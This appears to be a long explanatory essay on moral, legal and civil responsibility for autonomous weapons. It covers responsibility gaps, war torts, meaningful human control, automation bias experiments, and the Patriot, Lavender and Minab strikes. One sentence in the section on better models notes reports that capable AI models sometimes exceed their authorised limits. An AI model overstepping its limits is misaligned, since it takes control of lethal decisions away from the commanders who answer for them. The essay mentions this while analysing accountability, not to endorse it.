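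Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act independently enough that their commanders don't fully control them but are too young to answer for what they do. An army could decree that the commanding officer is responsible, but it would then risk punishing officers for things they could not control. Using the weapons is therefore unfair either to the people they kill or to the officers who send them.

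Sparrow's argument is narrower than people often assume. He wrote that the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. His main example was a future aircraft that deliberately bombs surrendering soldiers for reasons of its own, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. The drone in the convoy case made a mistake while pursuing a goal that people had set, and had no such reasons of its own. By Sparrow's account, it may be closer to a stray shell than to a child soldier, although, like the rover, it failed in a way that nobody could have predicted from its design.

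### What each of them knew, controlled and risked

| | Knew | Controlled | Risk taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The drone's weaknesses in trials, but not this one | The training data and target profile | That the data lacked something important |
| Testing authority | Four wrong attacks in 10,000 trials | Whether to certify the drone, and for what conditions | That rarer faults remained |
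| Commander | The certified error rate and reports from the road | The area, the time and whether to launch | That civilians might be on this road |
| Operator | The order and the pre-flight checks | The launch itself | Little beyond carrying out a lawful order |
| State | Everything its agencies knew between them | The whole programme | That some attack, somewhere, would go wrong |

Simpson and Müller deny that child soldiers create a responsibility gap. Joseph Kony abducted and armed children for his Lord's Resistance Army in Uganda, and people readily blame him for the killings they carried out. Similarly, someone who lets a learner driver take a car out alone is responsible if the learner crashes. The argument is convincing about Kony because arming children is already wrong, but the drone's commander had good evidence that the drone was fit for the task.

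The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich replied in 2019 that commanders control more than Sparrow allows. He says a commander controls an outcome if it would happen in all relevantly similar situations where the commander gave a certain order, and would not happen without it. The commander did not control whether the drone hit that convoy, because the same order on a cloudy evening might have led to no attack. But without the order the drone would have attacked nobody, so the commander did control whether people on the road were exposed to the risk. Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who starts a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer is obviously responsible for the death, even though he doesn't control which captive dies.

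Unlike the killer, the drone's commander does not want anyone dead, so Himmelreich adds the case of a mountain rescue commander who orders rangers to attempt a dangerous rescue in which both the injured climber and a ranger die. The rescue commander may have done nothing wrong, but still has to justify the decision and perhaps apologise. By this reasoning, the drone's commander owes the refugees' families an explanation for taking the risk. Himmelreich does not claim that the commander must also be to blame, because blame would depend on factors such as recklessness or negligence. His reply identifies someone who has to answer for the refugees' deaths, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves punishment.

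The more attacks someone oversees, the easier it is to foresee that at least one will be wrongful. If the trials reflect real conditions and errors are independent, a commander who orders one attack runs a 0.04% risk that it will be wrongful. The risk of at least one wrongful attack is about 18% for a general who oversees 500 and about 98% for a state that plans 10,000. No individual expected the attack on the convoy, but the ministry that bought the drones could have predicted that something like it would happen. This is a good reason to consider the state's responsibility first.

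Simpson and Müller accept that nobody may be to blame for such a death, but they don't think this makes the weapon impermissible. If the weapon's tolerance level, the degree of reliability it must have, is justified and everyone kept to it, then nobody failed to do what morality required. The attack still infringed the refugees' right not to be attacked. Compensation can therefore be due without blame, just as a company may owe compensation to a patient harmed by a drug it was right to sell.

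Much depends on whether the tolerance level is justified and whether people keep to it. Simpson and Müller would blame officials who failed to regulate the weapon, engineers who built it below standard and commanders who used it outside its approved conditions. Nobody has published enough trials to show that today's autonomous weapons meet any such standard, so several people would probably be to blame for a wrongful attack by one of them. The responsibility gap is mainly a problem when good weapons are used carefully, so whoever sent an experimental drone to a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia cannot plead it as a defence.

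### Who could be guilty of a crime

A person can help cause an unlawful killing without being guilty of it. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that guilt also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness, which are hard to show when a machine behaves unpredictably. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof similarly argued in *War Torts* (2016) that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or wipe out a village without anyone being guilty of a war crime, because war crimes require wilful action. She thinks it would be wrong to convict anyone in such a case.

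"Wilful" usually covers recklessness as well as intent, but courts differ. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, whereas the statute of the International Criminal Court normally requires intent and knowledge. The commander in the convoy case is innocent under either standard. If the commander had known that testers never tried the drone on civilian lorries, and had launched it anyway hoping the road was empty, that would have been reckless. A court that accepts recklessness could then convict, while one that requires intent and knowledge might have to acquit.

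The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller doubts that the accountability gap is unique to machines. A soldier who honestly mistakes a refugee lorry for a rocket launcher and fires does not commit a war crime either. In his view, a gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the one that already exists for human soldiers. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, replies that the two gaps can't be neatly compared, because people and machines now produce targeting errors together. Programmers choose parameters, other workers label the data, and software shapes what commanders see. She wants accountability to cover the errors of this whole system.

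Heller's comparison is fair for the convoy as described. Bo's approach would help investigators find fault where no single mistake looks serious, for example if a labeller, a tester and an intelligence officer had each missed part of the problem. But several innocent errors do not make any one person guilty of a crime, so Bo's approach is more useful for deciding where to look for negligence than for deciding whom to convict.

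Under military law's doctrine of command responsibility, officers can also be held criminally responsible for their subordinates' crimes. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) explains that a crime must have occurred, the commander must have known or had reason to know of it, and the commander must have had effective control but failed to prevent or punish it. The first requirement is a problem because a drone has no guilty mind and so cannot commit a crime.

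In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) propose that judges adapt the doctrine by recognising "digital subordinates" and "digital co-perpetrators". They developed the idea from Israel's use of the decision-support systems Lavender and Gospel in Gaza, and they prefer it to strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. In the drone case, their proposal might remove the obstacle that a machine cannot commit a crime, but the commander would still not be guilty because the commander had no reason to expect the attack.

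It could matter a great deal after the engineers' report. If the army keeps flying the same model and it attacks a second convoy with drums on the roofs, that failure was foreseeable. The commander knew of the danger and could have grounded the drones, but did not.

A state could also make it a crime to deploy an autonomous weapon negligently, for instance without the required tests. Courts could then convict careless officers, but nobody in the convoy case. To convict someone there, the state would have to punish people who had met all their legal duties.

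Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept responsibility in advance, which they call a "blank check". A general who signed one could be bound to face the victims' families, pay from a fund and resign. Rules can impose such duties on anyone, but neither a rule nor an agreement to take the blame makes a person blameworthy, just as a mother who offers to serve her son's prison sentence does not become guilty of his crime.

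### Who should pay

Compensation doesn't depend on a guilty mind, as the law blog Rethinking SLIC points out. The families could try to sue the drone's maker for negligence. The maker would say that nobody could have foreseen the water drums. But Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue in *Law at the Speed of AI* that foreseeability in civil law concerns the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens, so an AI agent's unpredictability is itself a foreseeable risk. Here, everyone involved knew that the drone might mistake civilian vehicles for military ones.

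But negligence also requires a failure to take reasonable care, and the maker took reasonable care, so the families would probably lose if a court heard their case at all. Human Rights Watch lists immunity for military manufacturers among the obstacles to such claims. Peter Asaro told the Future of Life Institute, "You don't really have liability in war." He said the American military could sue a supplier for a bad product, but that a victim is in a different position.

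The state looks like a better defendant. It is responsible for what its armed forces do, according to the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, which *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* treats as the authoritative statement of the law. The families wouldn't have to prove any individual guilty, but they would have to show that the state broke a rule. The state could reply that the law forbids *directing* attacks at civilians, and that its people directed this one at rocket launchers after taking every feasible precaution. If that defence succeeds, the killing was a lawful accident, and nobody is liable for lawful but unintended harm, however many civilians it kills. This accountability gap existed long before autonomous weapons, and Crootof (2022), in *War Torts*, describes it as built into the law of war.

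In 2016, Crootof proposed creating "war torts". A tort is a civil wrong for which the victim can claim a remedy. Domestic tort law developed in response to the Industrial Revolution, when useful machines began to injure large numbers of strangers without anyone intending it. She thinks autonomous weapons are similar because they are too useful to ban but bound to cause terrible accidents. States would be strictly liable for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons, so they would have to pay without victims proving fault. The refugees' families would need to show only that the state's drone attacked civilians, not what was wrong with its software.

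This would put the cost on the party that knew most about the overall risk and had the most power to reduce it, and would give the army a financial reason to improve the drone. But if the rule covered only autonomous weapons, a state might save money by going back to soldiers, even if the machines caused half as many wrongful deaths. Extending war torts to other weapons, as Crootof proposed in 2022, would avoid this.

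Getting states to agree would be harder. Crootof notes that governments have negotiated more than a dozen treaties on civil liability for environmental damage, but that few have entered into force. Most states have no formal system for compensating civilians whom their forces harm, and those that pay usually do so case by case, often to win over the local population. A rich state might also decide that it can easily afford to pay and keep killing, particularly if it bases the payments on wages where the victims lived.

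### Who owes the families an explanation

Sparrow thinks families are entitled to know why their relatives died, and paying them compensation would not meet that need. If the army kept adequate records, a law could largely meet it by requiring an inquiry after every suspected wrongful attack and naming the official who must present the findings.

The inquiry can explain only part of what happened, because nobody can read off what a trained model has learned. Engineers may be able to show that removing the drums changes the model's classification, but not explain why. Officials can more easily explain why they used this drone, what error rate they accepted and why they thought the attack was worth the risk.

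Such explanations would also make it harder for officials to blame the software for their decisions. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a U.S. Department of Defense institute in Hawaii, warns that confidence scores and approval procedures can act as "a kind of moral car wash". Leaders may come to see violence as something the system authorised rather than something they chose.

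### Whom people blame

Public reactions might encourage this. In *On the moral responsibility of military robots*, Hellström (2012) predicted from conceptual analysis that as robots become more autonomous, people will assign them more responsibility. Some experimental evidence is consistent with that prediction. In survey experiments published in 2019, the psychologist Bertram Malle and colleagues described a missile strike on a terrorist compound that would endanger a child. A human drone pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI system had to decide whether to launch. About 72% of respondents were comfortable making moral judgements about the AI, and 51% about the drone.

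Those who did judge the machines held them to much the same standard as the pilot but assigned blame differently, probably because they were more inclined to see the pilot as part of a chain of command, which could justify the decision. The experiments measured blame only for the pilot or machine that made the decision, so they can't show whether people blame a commander less when they blame the machine. They also don't show that a machine deserves blame. But if many people are willing to blame one, a government that wants to avoid questions about its own decisions has an incentive to let them.

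### Whether better models narrow the gap

Better models should cause fewer wrongful deaths, so the question of who is responsible should arise less often. But developers fix the failures they foresee, so the failures that remain will tend to be ones nobody thought of.

Suppose an old model makes 20 wrongful attacks in every 10,000, and a new one makes four. Eighteen of the old model's wrongful attacks come from known weaknesses, such as errors in fog, and a careful commander would have avoided them. The other two are complete surprises, with nobody to blame. Of the new model's four, one comes from a known weakness and three are surprises. Wrongful attacks have fallen by 80%, but those with nobody to blame have risen from two to three, and from 10% of the total to 75%. No published test data seem to settle whether real models follow this pattern.

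The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that unpredictability need not rule out even self-learning weapons if armies use them only under restricted conditions. A drone confined to open sea, for example, has fewer unfamiliar objects to misclassify than one over a road. Some unexpected behaviour also stops being an excuse once it is publicly known. Companies have reported that their most capable models sometimes exceed their authorised limits, so a commander who let such a model plan attacks could hardly claim that nobody foresaw it doing so.

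If the pattern does hold, an army that strictly followed Sparrow's condition would have to keep the old model, although it makes five times as many wrongful attacks as the new one. Sparrow objects to weapons for which it is *typically* impossible to hold anyone responsible. The old model passes because someone is to blame for 18 of its 20 wrongful attacks, and the new one fails. People living near the road would surely choose the new model, and ask the state to guarantee in advance that it would pay for any mistakes and explain them.

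## Human control and whether human supervisors exercise it

If a person approved every attack, somebody would always have made the decision, and the responsibility gap would look much smaller. Most answers to objections to autonomous weapons therefore try to keep a human in or on the loop (Kozlovski, *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, 2025). But people can approve an attack without thinking about it. In September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions involving AI (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026).

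### Two conditions for control

Campaigners and diplomats call for "meaningful human control", a phrase that attracted wide support before anyone had explained in detail what it meant. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to explain it, starting from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an act if the process that produced it could respond to reasons and was their own. Someone whose phobia keeps them indoors while a neighbour lies injured in the street fails the first condition, and someone who acts under brainwashing fails the second.

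Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the weapon, its operators and the interface between them as one decision-making system. That system must meet two conditions to be under meaningful human control.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the human reasons that matter in the circumstances. Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy post but not to kill children. The system must detect children if, and only if, they are there, and change what it does accordingly. A system that gets the right answer by luck is not tracking. For example, one image classifier distinguished wolves from huskies by detecting snow in the background. It was correct on the photographs it was given, but it would have labelled any husky in the snow a wolf.

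*Tracing* means that the system's acts lead back to at least one person who designs or uses it and who understands both what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for it. Nobody meets this condition if the programmers know a drone's weaknesses but assume that the commander will answer for its use, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates the drone.

The two conditions do not guarantee good conduct. A commander who sends a drone into a village knowing that it can't tell civilians from combatants has meaningful control over it and is guilty of what it does.

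Kozlovski points out a gap in the first condition, tracking: reasons do not always favour one action. An officer who has weighed a target's value against the danger to people nearby may find attacking and holding fire equally defensible. A machine could respond to all the same reasons and still do either, so tracking alone would not settle what it ought to do.

American policy, set out in Directive 3000.09, instead requires the Department of Defense to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Arms Control Association observed that the department again left the phrase unexplained when it revised the directive in 2023, although CNAS (2023) calls it a centrepiece of the American position at the United Nations. The vague wording is useful because a gun that shoots down missiles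 needs less human judgement than a drone over a city. But the requirement concerns what the design allows, so a supervisor who could study every target but never does has not obviously breached it.

Suppose an officer has ten seconds to approve each target that the software proposes. The screen shows a blurred image of a house, the label "rocket team" and a confidence of 94%, but a family is sheltering inside. If neither the software nor the officer would detect the family in ten seconds, the attack goes ahead whether or not they are there, so the system fails the tracking condition. It also fails the tracing condition if the officer doesn't know which errors the software tends to make and nobody else in the chain both knows this and accepts responsibility. According to Kozlovski, an army can't fix that just by naming the officer as responsible, because the officer also needs suitable training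 and a real chance to act on the responsibility.

The same officer might meet the standard in the American wording, because the design lets the officer say no and nobody has specified how much judgement is appropriate.

Ten seconds is sometimes enough time to decide properly. A sailor who knows the ship's radar well and sees a missile approaching over empty sea can do so because there is little else to find out. The important question is whether the person would have decided differently if the facts had been different, and researchers can test that.

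### Nine thousand people and an aircraft

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The opposite error, *algorithm aversion*, is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is good.

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) reports an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. They practised five times with feedback, then did ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and either seven or ten seconds to answer. In eight of the nine experimental conditions, they received a recommendation after answering and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described to participants as either extensively tested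 and trained or still in training, and it was randomly right or wrong. In the ninth condition, they received no advice.

People who received advice changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the rate varied with an index of people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience with it. The rate was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that greater knowledge makes them more discerning.

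The pattern is plausible, but these percentages don't measure over-reliance directly, because they include people who used the advice well by switching to a correct recommendation. The top of the curve is also based on few people. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on an index that runs from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a later experiment that gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. It compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. Those figures understate how often wrong advice misled people, because they include rounds in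 which the advice was right. When the AI was wrong, the researchers' adjusted estimates for such switches are 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the difference but say they can't prove it. The cadets answered three years after the civilians, when AI was much more familiar, and they started out better at the task, getting 77% of the practice rounds right compared with 52% for the civilians. The estimates adjust for practice scores and AI background, but not for all the other differences between the two groups.

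Both groups also rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and Kahn and colleagues infer from this that aversion is the more common error. That inference is less convincing, because the number of rounds they analysed is about what one would expect if they included every easier round with AI advice. If so, the 45% includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

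However, aversion to automation can kill people. The same researchers write that the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified the Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

Real supervision differs from the experiment in ways that probably make over-reliance worse. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the machine's, whereas an officer approving targets often sees the machine's proposal first. Participants also did not have to make hundreds of decisions in a night, as an officer might. The experiment could test only errors of *commission*, in which people act on bad advice. A different experiment is needed to test errors of *omission*, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning.

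Better software won't necessarily help supervisors either. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Suppose an old system proposes 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, and a wary supervisor catches 30 of the errors. A new system gets only ten wrong, but the supervisor has come to trust it and catches two. Wrongful attacks fall from 20 to eight, so people near the targets are safer, even though the supervisor catches a smaller share of the errors.

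### What the Patriot crews saw

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's accident summary, a symbol on the operators' screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, was coming straight at them. The operators sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft are supposed to answer and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The ministry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

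Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy fighter and killed its pilot. Horowitz and Kahn attribute both accidents to a chain of human and machine failures that began with an error in an automated aid and worsened because the organisation habitually defaulted to the automated settings.

In the Tornado case, the crew had far more time than an officer who approves targets in seconds, but nearly everything they knew came from the system that had made the mistake. Looking at the same wrong symbol for a minute was therefore a weak check. They also believed that the missile was aimed at them, so waiting seemed likely to get them killed. That pressure would be absent if the target were a building.

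### How long Israeli officers took

The Israeli army has reportedly used Lavender, a decision-support system, to identify suspected militants in Gaza. In April 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person the system marked, mainly to check that the target was a man. The army denied using an AI system to identify militants. It said that its systems are tools for analysts and that analysts must examine each target independently.

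Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later investigation by The Washington Post, they write that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before accepting a target. If they are right, people exercised control by setting a threshold that applied to everyone on the list. The officers who chose the threshold would then bear more responsibility than whoever approved a particular name. Outsiders can't tell which account is correct without the army's records, and both could be true of different units or months.

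### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States and Iran, American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including 123 children.

The facts about the site are the best established. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had once been inside the base's perimeter. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026), the school had its own website, and satellite images show that a wall separated it from the base by 2016.

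Officials familiar with the Pentagon's inquiry say the main targeting database still listed the site as a military facility. One analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to that database, according to The New Indian Express's *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*. The Pentagon has not published the inquiry, so this rests on officials' accounts, but several outlets have reported it and nobody seems to dispute it.

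The military was also using Maven, Palantir's targeting platform, which combines intelligence from many sources to propose and rank targets. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's Claude to rank targets and draft legal justifications. Anthropic's refusal two days before the strike concerned fully autonomous weapons, and Maven is not one. None of this shows that Claude was involved in choosing the school.

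Accounts differ on AI's part in the mistake. Officials told Bloomberg that some personnel had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Former military officials had earlier blamed humans, not AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (23 October 2026). In the same article, the retired general David Petraeus said he believed that a human had made the final decision.

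No published evidence shows that a machine decided by itself to attack the school. In March, more than 120 members of Congress asked whether a human had verified the target, but there is no public answer. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The United States denies the mission's claims, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

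If the officials are right about Maven, this was an error of omission, which the West Point experiment couldn't test. People saw no warning and assumed that somebody or something had checked; they didn't have to accept bad advice against their own judgement. The database was wrong before any AI read it, so it would be a mistake to blame only the software. But the approval process was meant to catch such errors and failed to do so.

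### Three conclusions from weak supervision

If human approval often adds little, armies could supervise better, make decisions more slowly, or stop claiming that humans are in control and let the machine decide. Each option has some merit.

The cadets' results suggest that supervision can be better, since they were less than half as likely as civilians to follow the AI when it was wrong. Kahn and colleagues also cite research that the most effective designs make people check a recommendation independently. An officer could be required to classify a target before seeing the software's answer, or to confirm it from a source the software hasn't used. An army could also measure what its supervisors contribute by mixing known false targets, which it would never actually attack, into the queue and counting how many each officer rejects. After Minab, Palantir built tools to re-examine intelligence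 and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers had missed. These tools may well help, but they could also strengthen the expectation that software will catch every error, which was allegedly part of the problem.

The case for going slower is that careful checking takes time and armies often have it. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran. Giving each target ten minutes of one person's attention would take about 167 hours, which 21 people, a small number for a large military, could cover in an eight-hour shift. A building that has stood in the same place for years will usually still be there tomorrow, and someone with ten minutes and a recent satellite image could have seen the school's playground. This reasoning doesn't apply to a rocket launcher that is about to move or to an incoming missile. It is a separate question whether competition with a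 fast enemy would force armies to give up that time in general.

The argument for full autonomy starts from the drawbacks of empty approval. It takes time, needs a radio link that the enemy can jam, and lets commanders blame a junior officer who never had a real chance to say no. In the invented figures used earlier to compare policies, humans with machine advice caused 15 wrongful deaths per 1,000 attacks and the machine alone caused 20. If the humans approve everything, they also cause 20, so removing them adds no deaths. It might even prevent some, because an army that could no longer claim a human check would have to show that the machine was safe without one.

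This argument is right about the drawbacks of empty approval. But it shows only that the machine alone would be no worse than the machine with a bad supervisor, and both may be unacceptable. At Minab, removing the last human from the process would not have corrected the wrong database entry, and the missiles would still have gone to the same building. The argument also assumes the supervisor's performance is fixed, though training and more time might improve it. It works best where the machine has passed a suitable test by itself and even a well-trained person could add nothing, as may be true of a ship's gun firing at missiles.

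### Oversight when nobody approves each attack

People can still control an autonomous weapon before, during and after its attacks. Suppose enemy artillery on tracked vehicles in a wooded valley is shelling a town. Everyone in the valley's only village has fled. A commander wants to send a reusable drone that carries small missiles and can find the guns by itself.

*Before the launch*, the commander sets limits, each of which restricts a different danger:

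- The drone may attack only tracked artillery, so people on foot and ordinary trucks are never targets.
- It must stay within an area of four by six kilometres that excludes the main road.
- It has 60 minutes, which limits how much the situation can change.
- It may attack twice, which limits the harm if it is wrong.

Even if each drone is limited to two attacks, one fault in a model shared by 100 drones could cause 200 wrongful attacks. The commander also needs a limit for the whole fleet.

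Setting sensible limits on a weapon's use requires understanding the weapon. Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, lists what a general should consider first, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in the place where it would be used, whether the staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could take control of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who cite his list, doubt that commanders can reliably assess all of this just because a procedure requires it.

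*During the mission*, an operator watches the drone's video and gets 20 seconds' warning before each attack. After 15 minutes the drone finds a gun. The operator sees nothing wrong and does not intervene, so the drone destroys the gun. After 30 minutes it selects another tracked vehicle, but the operator notices a stack of logs and a man in an orange jacket, and aborts the attack. Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues note in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (2025) that the computer scientist Noel Sharkey lists the power to suspend an attack as one requirement of meaningful human control.

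The power to stop attacks protects less than a duty to approve them, because a distracted supervisor who does nothing lets every attack go ahead instead of preventing it. Automation bias is therefore more dangerous in a supervisor who can only watch the weapon and stop it.

After 40 minutes the enemy jams the link. The drone has 20 minutes and one attack left, and it does whatever the commander decided before take-off. Flying home is safer for anyone who has wandered into the valley, while carrying on within its limits may save people in the town. The commander could also have allowed the drone to attack without a link only if the operator had not aborted any of its attacks. Under that rule, the drone would have lost its permission when the operator aborted its attack on the forestry vehicle. That seems right, since the drone had just shown that it could mistake civilian machinery for artillery.

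*After the mission*, investigators need a record of what the drone saw, how it classified each object, which version of the model it ran, what limits it had and when the link failed. The IEEE, an engineering body, recommends such audit trails for automated weapons, according to the review *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*. Here the record would show the confusion over the forestry vehicle, and the army could stop using that model near logging sites until engineers had fixed it. But an army is likely to know least about the attacks that nobody watched, because if the drone had crashed behind enemy lines after losing its link, the record of its last 20 minutes would probably have been lost too.

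An investigation helps humans keep control when the army acts on its findings before the next launch and when commanders know that somebody will read the log.

### Whether this is still human control

Asaro says it isn't, because he thinks a human must decide on each attack close to the time it happens, and nobody decided to destroy that particular gun at that moment. The legal scholar Mark Roorda disagrees. He thinks weapons can stay under control without an operator at the moment of attack if commanders have followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before launching them.

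Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven partly agree with both. Like Roorda, they think a person can control something from a distance in time and space, but they don't agree that today's procedures would be enough for every future weapon. They also think that robots of their day would be outside meaningful human control if they started attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment. The valley is more structured than a city, and the commander exercises some control by choosing it, much as separate lanes can keep a self-driving car away from cyclists it can't handle.

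| Case | Would a change in the facts change the attack? | Does someone understand the weapon and answer for it? | Does a human decide just before each attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer approves every proposal within seconds | Only if the software notices | Doubtful | In form |
| Drone in the valley, link working | Yes, if the software or the operator notices | Yes, if the commander knows its weaknesses | No, but a human can stop it |
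| Same drone, link lost | Only if the commander foresaw the change | Yes, on the same condition | No |
| Drone roaming a province for a month, no link | Rarely | Doubtful | No |

A commander's control over a drone weakens the longer the communications link is down. If the two sides agree a ceasefire five minutes after the link fails, the commander no longer has any reason to attack but can't call off the drone, which may still fire. A limit of 10 minutes without a link would preserve more control than a limit of 20, and a limit of a month would preserve almost none.

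Only the first row of the table has a human decision just before each attack, yet it may involve the least human thought. Asaro could fairly reply that pressing a button by reflex isn't a decision. If so, the test is how much a person's thinking affects who dies. A commander who spends an hour setting limits for one valley can do better on that test than an officer who approves 180 names in an hour.

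## What approval rules require, and who sets them

Commanders will spend an hour setting limits for one valley only if somebody requires them to. Somebody also has to decide who tests the drone beforehand and who may refuse to approve it. Such rules are an ethical framework in the second sense, because they bind people and institutions, not the machine. International law has one such rule, which covers every new weapon. The United States has a much more detailed policy for autonomous weapons, which President Trump has ordered the Pentagon to revise. In 2026, Anthropic tried to hold the Pentagon to a condition that the company had set.

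### The legal review of a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The state's lawyers consider how the army expects to use the weapon, but they don't have to foresee every possible misuse. They can also approve it with conditions. For example, they might approve a drone that hunts tracked artillery for use in empty country but not in towns.

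Each state reviews its own weapons and does not have to publish the result or announce that it held a review. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon's own policy requires legal reviews.

The legal review of a rifle is fairly easy. Lawyers need to know what its bullets do to a body, but the soldier decides whether to aim it at a civilian. An autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so its lawfulness depends partly on how often it selects the wrong ones in the places where the army will use it. Lawyers therefore need test results to judge it. If all 3,000 trials took place in daylight, lawyers could justify approving the weapon only for use in daylight.

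The review also depends on the army using the same weapon that the lawyers approved. Suppose a review takes two months and engineers update the model every two weeks. By the time the lawyers approve a version, the engineers will have produced four newer ones. The army can wait for a review of every update, in which case its drones will always run software that is at least two months old, or it can skip the reviews and use software the lawyers haven't approved.

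A more practical solution is to approve a range of changes in advance. Lawyers could let engineers retrain the model as long as its list of targets stayed the same and each version passed the same tests. Adding a new kind of target, or moving the drone from the desert to a city, would trigger a new review. This approach makes the tests more important, but after twenty versions engineers may have learned to pass them without making the weapon safer. Advance approval also fails for a system that changes through what it remembers, because no engineer declares a change.

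Lawyers first have to decide whether a frontier model is a weapon. Article 36 also covers a new "means or method of warfare", which could include software that chooses targets for a missile battery. But an army could class the same model as office software and point out that the missiles passed their own review long ago. No review of the Tomahawk missile could have found the outdated database entry behind the strike on the school in Minab.

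### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Directive 3000.09 sets out what the Department of Defense has to do before it gives a fully autonomous weapon to its troops. It does not ban these weapons or require a human to approve each attack, though people sometimes read it that way. The full text is in *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

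The department must test the weapon and its software in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts, and retest them after changes. The design must let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls and switch functions off. People who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war.

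Most fully autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials, once before formal development starts and again before the weapon enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first and the under secretary for acquisition at the second. They must be satisfied with the testing, the limits on time and area, the room for human judgment and the legal review. The 2023 version created a working group to support these reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

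Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though not from testing or legal review.

| Weapon | Senior review? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that can attack only the column a commander selected | No | It is semi-autonomous and has no autonomous mode |
| Supervised gun that shoots down missiles approaching a crewed ship | No | It defends people locally against objects |
| Supervised gun that does the same for an uncrewed vessel | No | The exemption also covers deployed drones and robot ships |
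| Jammer that finds and disrupts enemy radars by itself | No | It uses non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects |
| Drone that searches a valley for artillery to destroy | Yes | It chooses what to attack, and no exemption applies |

The exemptions mostly follow the moral distinctions in this debate, and none lets a fully autonomous weapon select people as targets without senior approval. But the Directive does not forbid such a weapon, so three officials could approve one.

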